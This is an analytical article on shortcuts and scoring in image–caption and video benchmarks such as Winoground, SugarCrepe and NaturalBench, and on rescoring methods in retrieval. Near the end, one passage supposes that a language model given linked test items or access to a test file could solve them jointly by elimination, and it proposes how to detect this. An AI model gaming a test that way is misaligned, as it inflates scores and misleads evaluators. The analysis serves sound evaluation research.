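| The reordered words have unrelated meanings | 30 | The phrase "banana split" |
| A caption fits both images, or neither, when judged alone | 46 | |
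| An important detail is hard to see | 38 | A person's eye colour |
| An image is unusual | 56 | |
| A caption is awkward or unusual | 50 | "the water rests below the sail" |
| The group needs outside knowledge or complex reasoning | 78 | Reading the French words for hot and cold |

The other 171 groups had none of these complications. Models still did poorly on them, so the complications explain only part of Winoground's difficulty. CLIP beat chance on all three scores only in the 30 groups where the reordered words had unrelated meanings. It never chose the right image for both captions in the groups where an important detail was hard to see.

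Diwan and colleagues also tested whether the models failed because the two captions were too similar. They reworded each caption in several ways, then checked whether a simple classifier could separate the versions of one caption from those of the other using a model's internal representations. For LXMERT and UNITER, it did so perfectly in more than 80% of cases. Yet giving the models the reworded captions raised their group scores by at most one point. Diwan and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is probably connecting captions to images. The evidence is weaker for CLIP, where the same classifier succeeded in only 3.5% of cases.

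### Wrong captions that are never correct

Many other tests show a model one image with its true caption and one or more altered captions. An altered caption is never the correct answer to another item, so a text-only model can learn or guess what wrong captions look like. Several benchmarks made the altered captions by automatically swapping or replacing words, which produced sentences such as "The grass is eating the horse".

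In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two programs that rated captions without access to the images, one for plausibility and the other for grammar. On nine of ten tasks from existing benchmarks, choosing the caption that one of these programs rated higher beat all 17 versions of CLIP they tested. In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave the captioning model BLIP random noise in place of the image. BLIP scored 99.1% on a five-option task from ARO, one of these benchmarks, while CLIP scored 60% with the real images.

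Hsieh and colleagues created SugarCrepe to fix this. They had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible wrong captions, then manually removed any that correctly described the image. For every item they kept in which either of the two text-only programs rated the true caption higher, they also kept one in which that program rated the wrong caption higher by a similar margin. On the final 7,512 items, both programs scored about 50%, which is chance, and people scored between 97% and 100% on each type of item.

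SugarCrepe also showed that earlier training gains had been exaggerated. Hsieh and colleagues trained CLIP to reject captions with automatically swapped words. The model scored 94.5% on a test with the same kind of wrong caption, compared with 68.8% after ordinary training on the same images. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, the scores were 76.2% and 70.8%. The gain fell from about 26 points to 5, probably because the model had mostly learned to recognise unnatural sentences.

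But balancing the items against two programs didn't stop others from answering many of them correctly without the images. Lin and colleagues found that BLIP, still seeing only noise, scored between 71% and 77% on SugarCrepe's three main types of item. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a model on captions alone, and it averaged 78.8%. Further training on captions from COCO, the photograph collection that supplied SugarCrepe's true captions, raised this to 82.3%, compared with 72.9% for CLIP with the images.

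One remaining clue was length. When ChatGPT made a caption wrong by adding an object or attribute, the caption usually became longer. Language models tend to give longer sentences a lower total probability, so choosing the more probable caption gave the right answer in 92% to 94% of these items. Balancing had removed the patterns used by the grammar program that Hsieh and colleagues chose, but related programs could still detect others. Udandarao and colleagues tried two close relatives of that program, which scored about 68%, against 53% for the original.

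Lin and colleagues tried to remove the advantage of recognising likely captions from the model's score instead of from the test. BLIP can rate a caption by its probability of generating it from the image, but this favours captions that are common for any image. They corrected the score by dividing by the caption's general probability:

score = P(caption | image) / P(caption)^α.

α sets the strength of the correction, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The table shows how full correction changed BLIP's scores. The Winoground figures are for choosing the right caption for both images, and the SugarCrepe figures are for captions with one element replaced.

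| Test | No correction | Full correction |
|---|---|---|
| ARO, five-option task | 99.5% | 44.5% |
| SugarCrepe | 93.3% | 83.2% |
| Winoground | 27.5% | 33.7% |

Preferring common captions helps when the wrong captions are strange, so removing this preference greatly lowered BLIP's accuracy on ARO. It also lowered accuracy on SugarCrepe, which is more evidence that the wrong captions there still differed from the true ones. On Winoground, each caption is correct for one image and wrong for the other, so a preference for one of them lowers accuracy, and removing it helped.

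Udandarao and colleagues recommend scores like Winoground's group score for this reason. They also advise designers to take the right and wrong material from the same kind of source. Group scoring may not be enough without this second precaution. If a group contains a real photograph with a human-written caption and a generated image with a machine-written caption, a solver could earn full marks by matching real with real and generated with generated, without understanding either scene.

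### When only one side is balanced

In NLVR2, a model decides whether a sentence is true of two photographs. *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (2018) introduced the test, in which each sentence appears with both "true" and "false" labels. A worker saw four pairs of related photographs, chose two of the pairs and wrote a sentence that was true of those two but false of the others. The sentence alone therefore gives little information about the right label.

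The design didn't balance the photographs in the same way. In *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis*, Suhr and Artzi (2019) looked at 33,866 pairs of photographs that appeared in the training set twice, usually because two workers had each written a sentence for the same set. If the labels were independent, about 50% of these pairs would have had the same label both times, but 62.8% did. They think workers tended to choose the two pairs of photographs that looked most alike, since one sentence had to be true of both. The same pairs would then tend to get the label "true" whoever wrote the sentence.

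They estimate that a model could reach 83.53% on the development set by exploiting this bias perfectly and ignoring the sentences. That figure greatly overstates the problem, because the model would have to know the most common label for every pair of photographs, and the correct label for pairs that appear only once. Even if the labels had been random, such a model would be expected to score about 79%, because most pairs appear twice and half of those would have matching labels by chance.

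To remove the bias, Suhr and Artzi selected a subset in which each pair of photographs appears once with each label. On the development set, this left 2,300 of the 6,982 items. VisualBERT's score fell from 67.4% on the full set to 66.0% on the balanced subset, and LXMERT's fell from 74.9% to 74.0%. On the unreleased test set, neither model did worse on the balanced items. These models seem to have used the bias very little, although it was real. *Reasoning over Vision and Language* (2021) later used the same comparison and found no sign that its models relied on the bias.

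The original NLVR, which used computer-generated images, avoided the problem by controlling the images as well as the sentences. Suhr and Artzi note that with real photographs, assigning the labels in advance would have made a difficult writing task much harder. Their subset restores the balance afterwards but leaves out about two thirds of the development items.

### NaturalBench and Minimal Video Pairs

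*NaturalBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that balances photographs and questions from the start. Each group has two photographs and two questions, and each question has a different answer for each photograph. The designers searched a photograph collection for pairs that CLIP and BLIP-2 both matched to the wrong captions. They discarded pairs in which one caption fitted both photographs, then had ChatGPT write questions to tell the photographs apart. They kept a question only if two people independently agreed on the answers. The main English version has 7,600 photograph-question combinations.

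The designers checked for shortcuts by training GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers without the photographs. On the other half, it did no better than chance. After the same kind of training on six popular benchmarks, it scored well above chance. In MMStar's yes/no questions, for example, it could learn that "yes" was correct three times as often as "no".

People answered more than 90% of NaturalBench correctly. The main score for models requires all four answers in a group to be right, which independent coin flips would achieve in 6.25% of groups. GPT-4o, one of the strongest of the 55 models tested, was more than 50 points behind people. The models often gave the same answer to a question whatever the photograph showed. Strict scoring partly explains the low results, but the designers also chose photographs that existing models had confused, so the groups would probably be harder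 than average under any scoring rule.

Krojer and colleagues extended the idea to video in 2025 with Minimal Video Pairs, which has about 55,000 multiple-choice items on physical events. The two items in each pair have the same question and nearly identical videos, but different correct answers. The videos include people and robots handling objects, as well as tests of intuitive physics. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that the best models reached 40.2%, well below human performance.

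*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's main score gives credit only when both answers in a pair are right. If each question has two options, independent guessing would earn 25%. A pair score of 40.2% could correspond to an item accuracy as high as 70%, if the model got exactly one answer right in each of the remaining pairs. The 40.2% score is from 2025 and doesn't show what current models can do.

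Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026, partly for new purposes. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* adapts it to test what video models represent before anyone connects them to a language model. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) uses four of its subsets to test a training method.

Another approach is to filter existing video benchmarks. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes projects that remove questions a model can answer from the text alone, a single frame or shuffled frames. One of them, *Video-Index* (2026), draws on 115 multiple-choice benchmarks. Filtering takes less work than filming or finding matched videos but, as SugarCrepe shows, it removes only the shortcuts that the chosen tests can detect.

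### Whether pair scores are too strict

Pair scores give no credit for getting only one of the two items right, so a model with some ability can appear to have none. Item accuracy does credit the single correct answer, but a model can earn that credit without using the context.

Item accuracy is still useful on mirrored items. A model that ignores the context can't average above 50%, so a reliably higher score shows that it has used some of the context. Niven and Kao exposed BERT's shortcut with ordinary item accuracy. SugarCrepe has no such limit, so a text-only model could score 82% there. Most of the protection against shortcuts therefore comes from how designers build the items, and scoring by pair mainly makes the result harder to misread.

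A model that gets 75% of items right could have a pair score anywhere from 50% to 75%, depending on how its mistakes are spread across pairs. If its mistakes on the two items were independent, the expected pair score would be 0.75², or about 56%. A much lower score suggests that the model keeps choosing the same option for both items in a pair. In Ma and colleagues' tests of left and right, for example, LLaVA's pair score was 15.6%, about half the 29% expected from independent mistakes.

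There is good evidence that strict scores can hide differences between models. Diwan and colleagues measured Winoground group scores of 9.5% for CLIP, 7.25% for UNITER and 2.75% for LXMERT, all well below chance. They then had each model search all 800 Winoground images for the one that matched a caption. CLIP ranked the right image in its top five 72.4% of the time, compared with 45.0% for UNITER and 18.6% for LXMERT. But a model can do well on this search by recognising the right objects, since the top five has room for both images from a group. The search measures a real ability, though not the sensitivity to word order that Winoground is meant to test.

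Near-ties are a more serious problem because Winoground's group score counts only which similarity score is higher, however small the gap. In one group, about plants and a lightbulb, a version of VILLA was the only model to match everything correctly, but its margin was only 0.00013. A tiny change in one similarity score could have left it with no credit for the group.

Some near-ties come from the items themselves. For the caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them", one photograph shows a child looking through the magnifying glass, and the other shows the child holding it at their side. All ten people who judged the caption accepted it for both. In groups like this one, which depend on how people usually interpret a phrase, the human group score was only 41%. Thrush and colleagues expect that people would do much better if they saw both images and both captions together.

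Researchers can avoid many of these cases by using only the 171 groups without special complications, as *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) does. This makes the results less precise. For a group score of about 15%, the 95% margin of error is roughly 3.5 points with all 400 groups and 5 points with 171. Even on the full set, VinVL's 14.5% and FLAVA's 14.25% differ by a single group.

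## Solving image–caption groups jointly

Joint matching relies on the rule that each caption fits exactly one image. The solver compares complete assignments of captions to images and chooses the one with the highest total similarity.

Suppose two photographs share the captions "the dog is chasing the cat" and "the cat is chasing the dog". A model scores both photographs higher with the first caption, one by a lot and the other only slightly. If it judges them separately, it gives both the first caption and gets one wrong. A joint solver gives that caption to the photograph with the larger score difference, which leaves the second caption for the other photograph.

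Teachers face the same problem with matching exercises, in which students link two lists, such as historical events and dates. If both lists have five entries and each date fits one event, a student who knows four of the dates can work out the fifth by elimination. Loyola Marymount University's *Selected Response Items* advises teachers to make the lists different lengths or tell students that they can reuse responses. The University of Illinois' *Matching Test Items* and the University of Bristol's *Matching questions* also recommend listing more responses than questions to limit elimination. Winoground's groups have equal numbers of images and captions, and each caption matches only one image.

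### Scores under joint matching

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of joint matching on three benchmarks with two images and two captions per group: Winoground, MMVP-VLM and ColorSwap. MMVP-VLM pairs images that people can easily tell apart but CLIP represents similarly. ColorSwap tests whether a model connects colours with the right objects.

Their models included SigLIP-B16, which scores matches between images and text much as CLIP does, and GPT-4.1. They gave GPT-4.1 one image and one caption at a time, asked whether the image shows the caption, and used the probability of a "yes" as the score. A separate program then found the best assignment. They chose GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 didn't provide the necessary probabilities at the time, so the results provide little evidence about newer models.

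Some of the improvement would occur even if the models had no hidden ability, because random scores pass joint matching in 1/2 of groups and the group score in only 1/6. To estimate this part, we can imagine that a model knows the answer in a share K of groups and gives random scores in the rest. Its group score would be K + (1 − K)/6 and its joint-matching score K + (1 − K)/2. Combining the two gives

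expected joint matching = 40% + 0.6 × group score.

If the group score is below 1/6, the formula doesn't apply, and the table uses 50% instead.

| Benchmark and model | Group score | Joint matching expected with guessing | Actual joint matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | 50.0% | 67.00% |
| Winoground, GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 81.9% | 91.38% |
| MMVP-VLM, SigLIP-B16 | 22.96% | 53.8% | 81.48% |
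| MMVP-VLM, GPT-4.1 | 68.15% | 80.9% | 88.52% |
| ColorSwap, SigLIP-B16 | 30.33% | 58.2% | 88.00% |
| ColorSwap, GPT-4.1 | 91.08% | 94.6% | 97.42% |

On Winoground, guessing could explain about 40 of the 57 points that SigLIP-B16 gained and 12 of the 22 that GPT-4.1 gained. The estimate is rough because it assumes that each group is either known or guessed at random, which isn't quite true of real models. But SigLIP-B16's 67% is well above the 50% that random similarity scores would average, so its similarity scores contain information about the correct assignment.

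### Whether the group score hides ability

Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score underestimates models, partly because further training could turn success at joint matching into a higher group score. A researcher would train the model on the assignments it has chosen, without checking them against the answers, until each chosen pairing scores higher than the alternatives. Every group with a correct assignment would then pass the group score. The 67% and 91.38% are joint-matching scores, which they treat as equivalent to the group scores this training would produce.

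The training stores the result of the matching in the model, including whatever the solver gained from knowing that each caption fits one image, so the conversion doesn't show that the model had the ability beforehand. Zhu and colleagues calculate that the same procedure would raise a random model's expected group score from 1/6 to 1/2.

The opposing interpretation is that joint matching gives the solver extra information about how the test works. A replication helps to separate this from ability. In *Where Compositionality Hides*, Anudeep and Poddar (2026) obtained joint-matching scores between 64.5% and 70% on Winoground with five versions of CLIP and SigLIP. Their SigLIP-base model had a group score of 10.25%, the same as SigLIP-B16. Its joint-matching score was 67.25%, which differs from Zhu and colleagues' figure by one group.

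Anudeep and Poddar trace many failures to an offset between the two images' scores. One image may score higher than the other with both captions, perhaps because it shows the objects more clearly. For example, image 1 might score 0.34 with caption 1 and 0.32 with caption 2, while image 2 scores 0.27 with caption 1 and 0.29 with caption 2. Each image scores highest with its own caption, but caption 2 scores higher with image 1 (0.32) than with image 2 (0.29), so the group fails.

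To remove the offset, they average the numerical representations of the two captions, then subtract from each image's representation the part that points in the direction of that average. They prove that the subtraction never changes which caption scores higher for an image. It also makes the group score equal to the share of groups in which both images get the right caption. SigLIP-base's group score rose from 10.25% to 33%, and the five models gained between 21 and 27 points.

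This supports part of Zhu and colleagues' case, since the models had already chosen the right captions in those groups. However, the correction also uses information about the group. It works only with the two captions that belong together; using the average of an unrelated pair lowered one CLIP model's group score from 9% to 7%. The correction also raises the chance level from 16.7% to 25%, which is the probability of guessing both captions correctly.

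Anudeep and Poddar also report that when a model failed to choose the right image for both captions, the correct assignment still had the higher total in 60% to 64% of cases. A model with large offsets and no ability to tell the captions apart would reach 50%, so these figures show less hidden ability than they appear to.

Joint matching raises SigLIP-base to 67% by changing some of its caption choices. When both images score higher with the same caption, it gives one of them the other caption. A correction that left the caption choices unchanged could not raise SigLIP-base above 33%.

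The published version of Zhu and colleagues' paper lets us estimate how much the one-to-one rule contributes. When SigLIP-B16 chose a caption for each image separately, it got 62% right. This must be a share of individual images, because it got both images right in only 33% of groups. The two figures imply that it got exactly one image right in 58% of groups and neither right in 9%.

In those 58% of groups, it chose the same caption twice. A solver that applied the one-to-one rule and guessed at random between the two pairings would get half of these groups right, or 29% of all groups. With the 33% already answered correctly, the total would be 62%.

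| How the solver treats a Winoground group | SigLIP score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group score | 10.25% | 16.7% |
| Group score without the offset | 33% | 25% |
| One-to-one rule, with a coin flip when both images get the same caption | 62% | 50% |
| Joint matching | 67% | 50% |

About half of the 57-point rise therefore comes from the one-to-one rule and coin flips. Comparing the strength of the similarities adds only 5 more points. For CLIP-B16, it adds 2.5 points, from 57.5% with coin flips to 60% with joint matching.

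The 62% score on single images is a better measure of SigLIP's ability than 10.25% or 67%. The model does better than the 50% expected from guessing, which isn't visible in the group score, but it still gets more than a third of images wrong. Joint matching can help researchers diagnose failures, as long as they don't compare its scores directly with group scores.

Even correct choices may not show that a model understands word order. Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, point out that paired images in earlier benchmarks often show entirely different scenes, with 97% of pixels changing on average. A model might use some other difference between the scenes to match the captions.

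Their own benchmark has 1,776 pairs of synthetic images in which a single edit, such as changing a tin from red to blue, alters 8% of the pixels on average. All 22 of the CLIP-like models they tested scored at or below chance. Because the benchmark uses the same scoring as Winoground, an offset between the images could explain some of these failures too. Joint matching on the same pairs would help show how many.

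Researchers have continued to use the group score. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls it the main metric. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, agrees that it underestimates models but still reports results with it. On Winoground, the text-generating model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 62.8%, which rose to 66% when it first picked out which relationships described in the captions were relevant to the image.

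Bhattacharya gives the chance level as 6.3% instead of 16.7%, which wrongly treats the four comparisons in a group as independent.

### The comparison with people

GPT-4.1's group score on Winoground is 69.75%, about 16 points below the estimated human group score of 85.5%. Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first result above estimated human performance, but that figure is not a group score. Thrush and colleagues estimated human performance by showing crowdworkers one image and one caption at a time and asking whether they matched. At least ten people judged each combination, and the share who said yes served as its similarity score.

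Joint matching can't lower the human score. The guessing formula gives an expected human score of 91.3%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's. This estimate isn't reliable because people's mistakes aren't random, but it shows that the change in scoring alone could close the gap.

People would gain credit for the group about the child with the magnifying glass if it were scored jointly. The workers' answers tied on one caption but favoured the right photograph for the other, so the correct matching of captions to photographs has the higher total.

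The 85.5% is also a conservative baseline, not a ceiling on human ability. Thrush and colleagues chose to test crowdworkers rather than the experts who wrote the groups, whose score they take to be perfect. A fair comparison would give people the same information as the joint solver, or use the ordinary group score for both people and GPT-4.1.

### Training a model on its own matchings

Zhu and colleagues also developed Test-Time Matching, which trains a model on the test's images and captions without giving it the correct answers. Each round of training has four steps.

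1. The model scores every group, and a program finds the assignment with the highest total similarity.
2. The program calculates the margin between this total and the next highest.
3. It keeps the groups whose margin reaches a threshold and trains the model as if their assignments were correct.
4. It lowers the threshold for the next round, which starts with the updated model.

The first threshold usually admits 15% to 30% of the groups, and the last admits more than 90%. A high starting threshold keeps out many wrong assignments, because joint matching is more accurate when the margin is wide. As the model improves, lowering the threshold gives it more examples. CLIP and SigLIP models normally went through ten rounds.

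On Winoground, SigLIP-B16 started at 67% with joint matching and reached 72.5% with a falling threshold and 70.1% with a constant one. A rising threshold gave no improvement, because the model learned all of its own assignments in the first round, including the wrong ones.

| Benchmark and model | Joint matching | After Test-Time Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Winoground, SigLIP-B16 | 67.00% | 72.50% |
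| Winoground, CLIP-B16 | 60.00% | 65.44% |
| MMVP-VLM, SigLIP-B16 | 81.48% | 89.44% |
| MMVP-VLM, CLIP-B16 | 72.59% | 80.19% |
| ColorSwap, SigLIP-B16 | 88.00% | 94.25% |
| ColorSwap, CLIP-B16 | 77.67% | 85.75% |

The higher chance level of joint matching can't explain these gains, because both columns use the same scoring. The method also improved SmolVLM-256M, a small model that generates text, by 1.6 to 5.4 points on the three benchmarks.

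On MMVP-VLM, SigLIP-B16 narrowly overtook GPT-4.1, which scored 88.52% with joint matching, but only SigLIP-B16 had trained on the test groups. Danelski (2026) writes in a university announcement, *Making AI smarter without more training data*, that the method needs no new training data "beyond test questions". That exception is important because researchers normally use a benchmark to predict how a model will do on material it hasn't trained on.

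The correct answers may also have influenced the training indirectly. Zhu and colleagues adjusted the thresholds and learning rates for each combination of benchmark and model, and sometimes chose a starting threshold outside the usual range because it performed better. If they judged performance by scores on the test groups, they used the correct answers to choose the settings, even though they never gave them to the model.

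### Groups with one image and groups with none

Zhu and colleagues also applied the training to groups with one image and several captions, where joint matching has no advantage over the ordinary score. SigLIP-B16 gained 5 to 6 points on four parts of SugarCrepe. On WhatsUp, a benchmark of spatial relations with four captions per image, CLIP-B32 improved from 30.58% to 56.80% on one part and from 30.88% to 49.94% on the other.

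These results show that the method doesn't depend on elimination within a group, but not that the models learned to understand images better. SugarCrepe's true captions differ from its false ones in ways that models can detect without the images, so training on confident choices could strengthen that shortcut. Testing the trained model on a different benchmark would help distinguish better image understanding from a stronger shortcut.

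Zhu and colleagues also rearranged WhatsUp into groups of two images and two captions. Each set of groups tests a single contrast, such as left versus right.

| Contrast | Group score | Joint matching | After Test-Time Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right, part A | 0% | 40.78% | 95.87% |
| On and under, part A | 3.88% | 78.64% | 99.03% |
| Left and right, part B | 0% | 55.88% | 82.84% |
| In front and behind, part B | 0% | 47.06% | 66.67% |

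The first row is surprising because the model began with more wrong assignments than correct ones and ended up nearly perfect. This is probably because every group poses the same problem. A model that learns to separate left from right consistently will solve almost every group correctly or almost every group incorrectly, depending on which word it attaches to which side. If the most confident assignments in the early rounds are mostly correct, they can lead the model to attach the words to the correct sides across the whole set.

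This is similar to the ring of 11 items, where a weak clue in each item was enough to choose between two complete answer keys. But if the early assignments were mostly wrong, the same training could make the model consistently wrong.

The method can also work without groups by pooling all the images and captions in a test and assigning each caption to one image so that the total is as high as possible. The solver then has no information about which two images belong together. SigLIP-B16 scored 44.38% this way on Winoground, 39.63% on MMVP-VLM and 88% on ColorSwap. Further training raised these scores to 46.78%, 44.54% and 92%.

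Zhu and colleagues note that even the scores before training are far above the ordinary group scores, but the two measure different things. The Winoground score of 44.38% corresponds to 355 of the 800 images. It can't be a share of the 400 groups, because that would be 177.5 groups. A solver that always found the right pair of images for a caption and then guessed between them would average 50%. The 44.38% could therefore come largely from recognising what is in the images, without using word order.

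### Whether a language model could eliminate options unprompted

None of these experiments shows a language model using the one-to-one rule by itself. Zhu and colleagues' program did the matching for GPT-4.1, which never received two images or two captions together. The claim that a model could apply the rule unprompted is an inference from what the task requires.

The model would need to see several linked items at once and to know, or guess, that each option is correct only once. A tester could create these conditions by accident, for example by putting a whole Winoground group or a long list of VCR items into one prompt. The repeated options might be enough for the model to guess the rule. With two images and two captions, the reasoning is no harder than what students are expected to do according to the teachers' guides. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found that models that write out their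 reasoning already eliminate implausible options within a single item.

A model that could run code and read the test file could solve thousands of linked items jointly, as a team could with VCR's test items. Zhu and colleagues showed with their pooled version that a program can match all of a test's images and captions at once, although they supplied both the program and the rule.

Researchers could test for this by presenting the same items separately, together, and together with extra captions that fit none of the images. If a model scores higher when given the items together, and the extra captions remove much of that gain, it is probably eliminating options. Until someone runs such a test, the simplest precaution is to give the model each item in a separate conversation, without access to the test file.

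## One-to-one matching in retrieval test sets

The rule that each caption fits exactly one image also applies to retrieval sets with thousands of candidates. In text-to-video retrieval, a model ranks a collection of videos by how well each matches a given caption. A common test uses MSR-VTT, a dataset of 10,000 short web videos with 20 captions each. Its 1K-A test split has 1,000 videos with one caption each, so each caption has 999 distractors.

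The main score is *recall at rank 1*, the percentage of captions whose correct video is ranked first. Random guessing would score 0.1% on average, or one caption in 1,000, and so would assigning each caption a different video at random. The one-to-one rule doesn't raise the chance level because recall counts each caption separately. It helps only if the solver already has some evidence about which video fits which caption.

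### Hubs

Most retrieval models turn captions and videos into vectors (lists of numbers) and rank the videos by how close their vectors are to the caption's. A *hub* is a candidate that scores as the nearest match for many queries. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, counted how often each test video came up for the captions in five datasets. In each dataset, a few videos came up very often and others never did. One reason, proved by Wang, Jian and Xue (2023) in *Balance Act*, is that a vector near the centre of the data has a smaller average squared distance to the other vectors, which makes it more likely to be a near neighbour of many.

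Hubs limit the score directly. If each video is correct for one caption, a video that ranks first for 20 captions causes at least 19 errors.

In *A Strong and Robust Baseline for Text-Image Matching*, Liu and Ye (2019) pointed out that researchers can spot such errors without the answer key, because a correct item should be nearest to only one query. In the test set of COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, they found an item that was nearest to 51 queries and concluded that at least 50 of these matches were wrong. They also found that 79.2% of the 25,000 entries weren't nearest to any query.

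These figures probably exaggerate the problem. COCO has five captions per photograph, so the 25,000 entries contain only 5,000 different photographs. If the program always returns the same copy of a repeated photograph, 80% of the entries will never be ranked first, even with a perfect model. A photograph nearest to 51 captions could be right for up to five of them, but that one hub would still cause at least 46 errors.

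### Rescoring with the other test captions

Liu and Ye reduced the effect of hubs with *inverted softmax*, a method from research on translating word lists. It compares a caption's similarity to a video with the similarity of all the other test captions to that video. If s(q, v) is the similarity between caption q and video v, the new score is

exp(β × s(q, v)) / Σ exp(β × s(q′, v)),

where the sum runs over all test captions q′, and a higher β exaggerates the differences between them. A video that is similar to many captions has a large sum, which lowers its score with each of them.

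In the invented example below, each of the three captions belongs with the video of the same number. Video 2 is a hub, and β is 10.

| | Similarity to videos 1, 2 and 3 | Scores after inverted softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 1 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.26, 0.20 |
| Caption 2 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.22 | 0.22, 0.51, 0.25 |
| Caption 3 | 0.18, 0.32, 0.30 | 0.18, 0.23, 0.55 |

Before rescoring, all three captions are most similar to video 2, so recall at rank 1 is 33%. Afterwards, each caption scores highest with its own video and recall is 100%. The scores in each video's column now add up to 1. Caption 2 gets about half of video 2's total, which leaves less for the other two captions.

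*Dual softmax* multiplies the original similarity by this new score. For caption 1, the products are about 0.18, 0.08 and 0.04, so video 1 again ranks first. Another softmax turns each caption's products into probabilities without changing their order.

With only two captions and two videos, inverted softmax always gives the same result as joint matching. In larger sets, it favours a one-to-one assignment but doesn't require one. Liu and Ye suggested using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. Zhu and colleagues later used a similar assignment across a whole test set when they applied Test-Time Matching without groups.

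Yakovlev, Polyakov and colleagues (2023), in *Sinkhorn Transformations for Single-Query Postprocessing in Text-Video Retrieval*, proposed a method between these two, called *Sinkhorn rescoring*. It adjusts the scores so that each video's column adds up to 1, then does the same for each caption's row, and repeats both steps many times. In one of their examples, the same video ranked first for three captions about news programmes. Dual softmax corrected one of the two errors, by a margin of 0.2529 to 0.2528, and Sinkhorn rescoring corrected both.

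Two captions can still be matched to the same video after any number of steps, although Yakovlev and colleagues write that enough steps will prevent this. For example, the rows (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and (0.10, 0.35, 0.55) already have row and column totals of 1, but the first two captions both have their highest score for video 1. Exaggerating the differences between the original scores brings the result closer to the best one-to-one assignment.

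### How rescoring entered published comparisons

Rescoring can change which model appears best. On a COCO test with 1,000 photographs, inverted softmax raised Liu and Ye's score for finding a photograph's caption from 58.3% to 66.4%, above the 64.3% that a recent competing model had scored with ordinary ranking.

Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2022) brought dual softmax to video retrieval in *Improving Video-Text Retrieval by Multi-Stream Corpus Alignment and Dual Softmax Loss*. On the 1K-A split of MSR-VTT, dual softmax raised their CAMoE model's recall at rank 1 from 44.6% to 47.3% for finding videos from captions, and from 45.1% to 49.1% for finding captions from videos.

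It is unclear how much of the reported gains came from better training. Cheng and colleagues present dual softmax as a training method that compares the videos and captions within each batch. But one of their figures compares it with the "original inference method", which suggests that they also used it to rescore the test results.

Later papers handled these scores differently. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2022) excluded inverted softmax from the main comparison in *TS2-Net*, where CAMoE scores 44.6% and TS2-Net 47.0%. Wang, Jian and Xue list CAMoE at 47.3% and TS2-Net at 47.0%. The order of the two models therefore depends on which CAMoE score a researcher copies.

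Yakovlev and colleagues write that such methods had become standard, citing CLIP-ViP, DRL and InternVideo as examples of projects that used them. They add that some papers had set new records through rescoring alone.

In their own experiments, dual softmax raised recall for finding videos by between 1.4 and 10.3 points across three models and four datasets, using all the test captions and no change to training. For each model, the smallest gain was on MSVD, where each video has about 40 captions. Recall for finding captions on MSVD improved much more. CLIP4Clip, a video retrieval model based on CLIP, gained 2.3 points for finding videos and 18.3 for finding captions.

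The one-to-one rule may help explain the difference. Each caption in MSVD belongs with only one video, so a strong match with one video is a good reason to rule that caption out for the rest. A strong match with one caption shouldn't rule a video out for other captions, because each video has many.

### Captions from outside the test

Bogolin and colleagues object that rescoring with all the test captions is impractical in a real search system, where queries arrive one at a time. Inverted softmax and dual softmax both need other captions for comparison. With a single caption, inverted softmax gives every video a score of 1, and dual softmax leaves the original ranking unchanged.

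Bogolin and colleagues propose taking the captions from a *query bank*, a fixed collection used to identify which videos are hubs. A bank of training captions can show that a video scores highly with all kinds of captions, but not that another test caption fits it better. Comparing results with training captions and with test captions should therefore help separate correcting for hubs in general from using the test's structure.

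On the full MSR-VTT test, which has 2,990 videos with 20 captions each, the TT-CE+ model scored 14.9% without rescoring. Rescoring raised this to 17.3% with a bank of 60,000 training captions and to 17.5% with the test captions, so Bogolin and colleagues concluded that test captions weren't necessary.

Yakovlev and colleagues got a very different result when they rescored one test caption at a time, together with a random sample of training captions. The table gives recall at rank 1 for finding videos. The first row uses Bogolin and colleagues' method, a variant of inverted softmax, and the other rows use Sinkhorn rescoring.

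| Dataset and model | No rescoring | With training captions | With all test captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT full, TT-CE+ | 14.9% | 17.3% | 17.5% |
| MSR-VTT 1K-A, CLIP4Clip | 41.9% | 42.3% | 47.9% |
| MSR-VTT 1K-A, X-CLIP | 46.3% | 46.4% | 53.4% |
| DiDeMo, X-CLIP | 44.8% | 45.4% | 55.2% |
| ActivityNet, BLIP | 34.3% | 38.7% | 47.2% |

The value of β may explain some of the disagreement. Bogolin and colleagues used β = 20. Suppose each of a video's own 20 captions is 0.2 more similar to it than other captions are. Each would have about 55 times the weight of another caption, but together they would make up only about 2% of a sum over 60,000 captions. The sum would mainly measure the video's general popularity, which training captions can measure just as well. With a higher β, a video's own captions can dominate the sum, which gives the solver information that training captions can't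 provide.

Yakovlev and colleagues offer the alternative explanation that test captions correct for differences between the training and test data. Their experiment can't distinguish this from the one-to-one rule, because the training captions come from different data and also don't belong to any test video. Their sample may also have been too small. Wang, Jian and Xue, who built their banks only from training data, raised X-CLIP from 46.3% to 48.6% on MSR-VTT with inverted softmax. If that result is comparable, a good bank built from training data can provide about a third of the seven points X-CLIP gained from the test captions.

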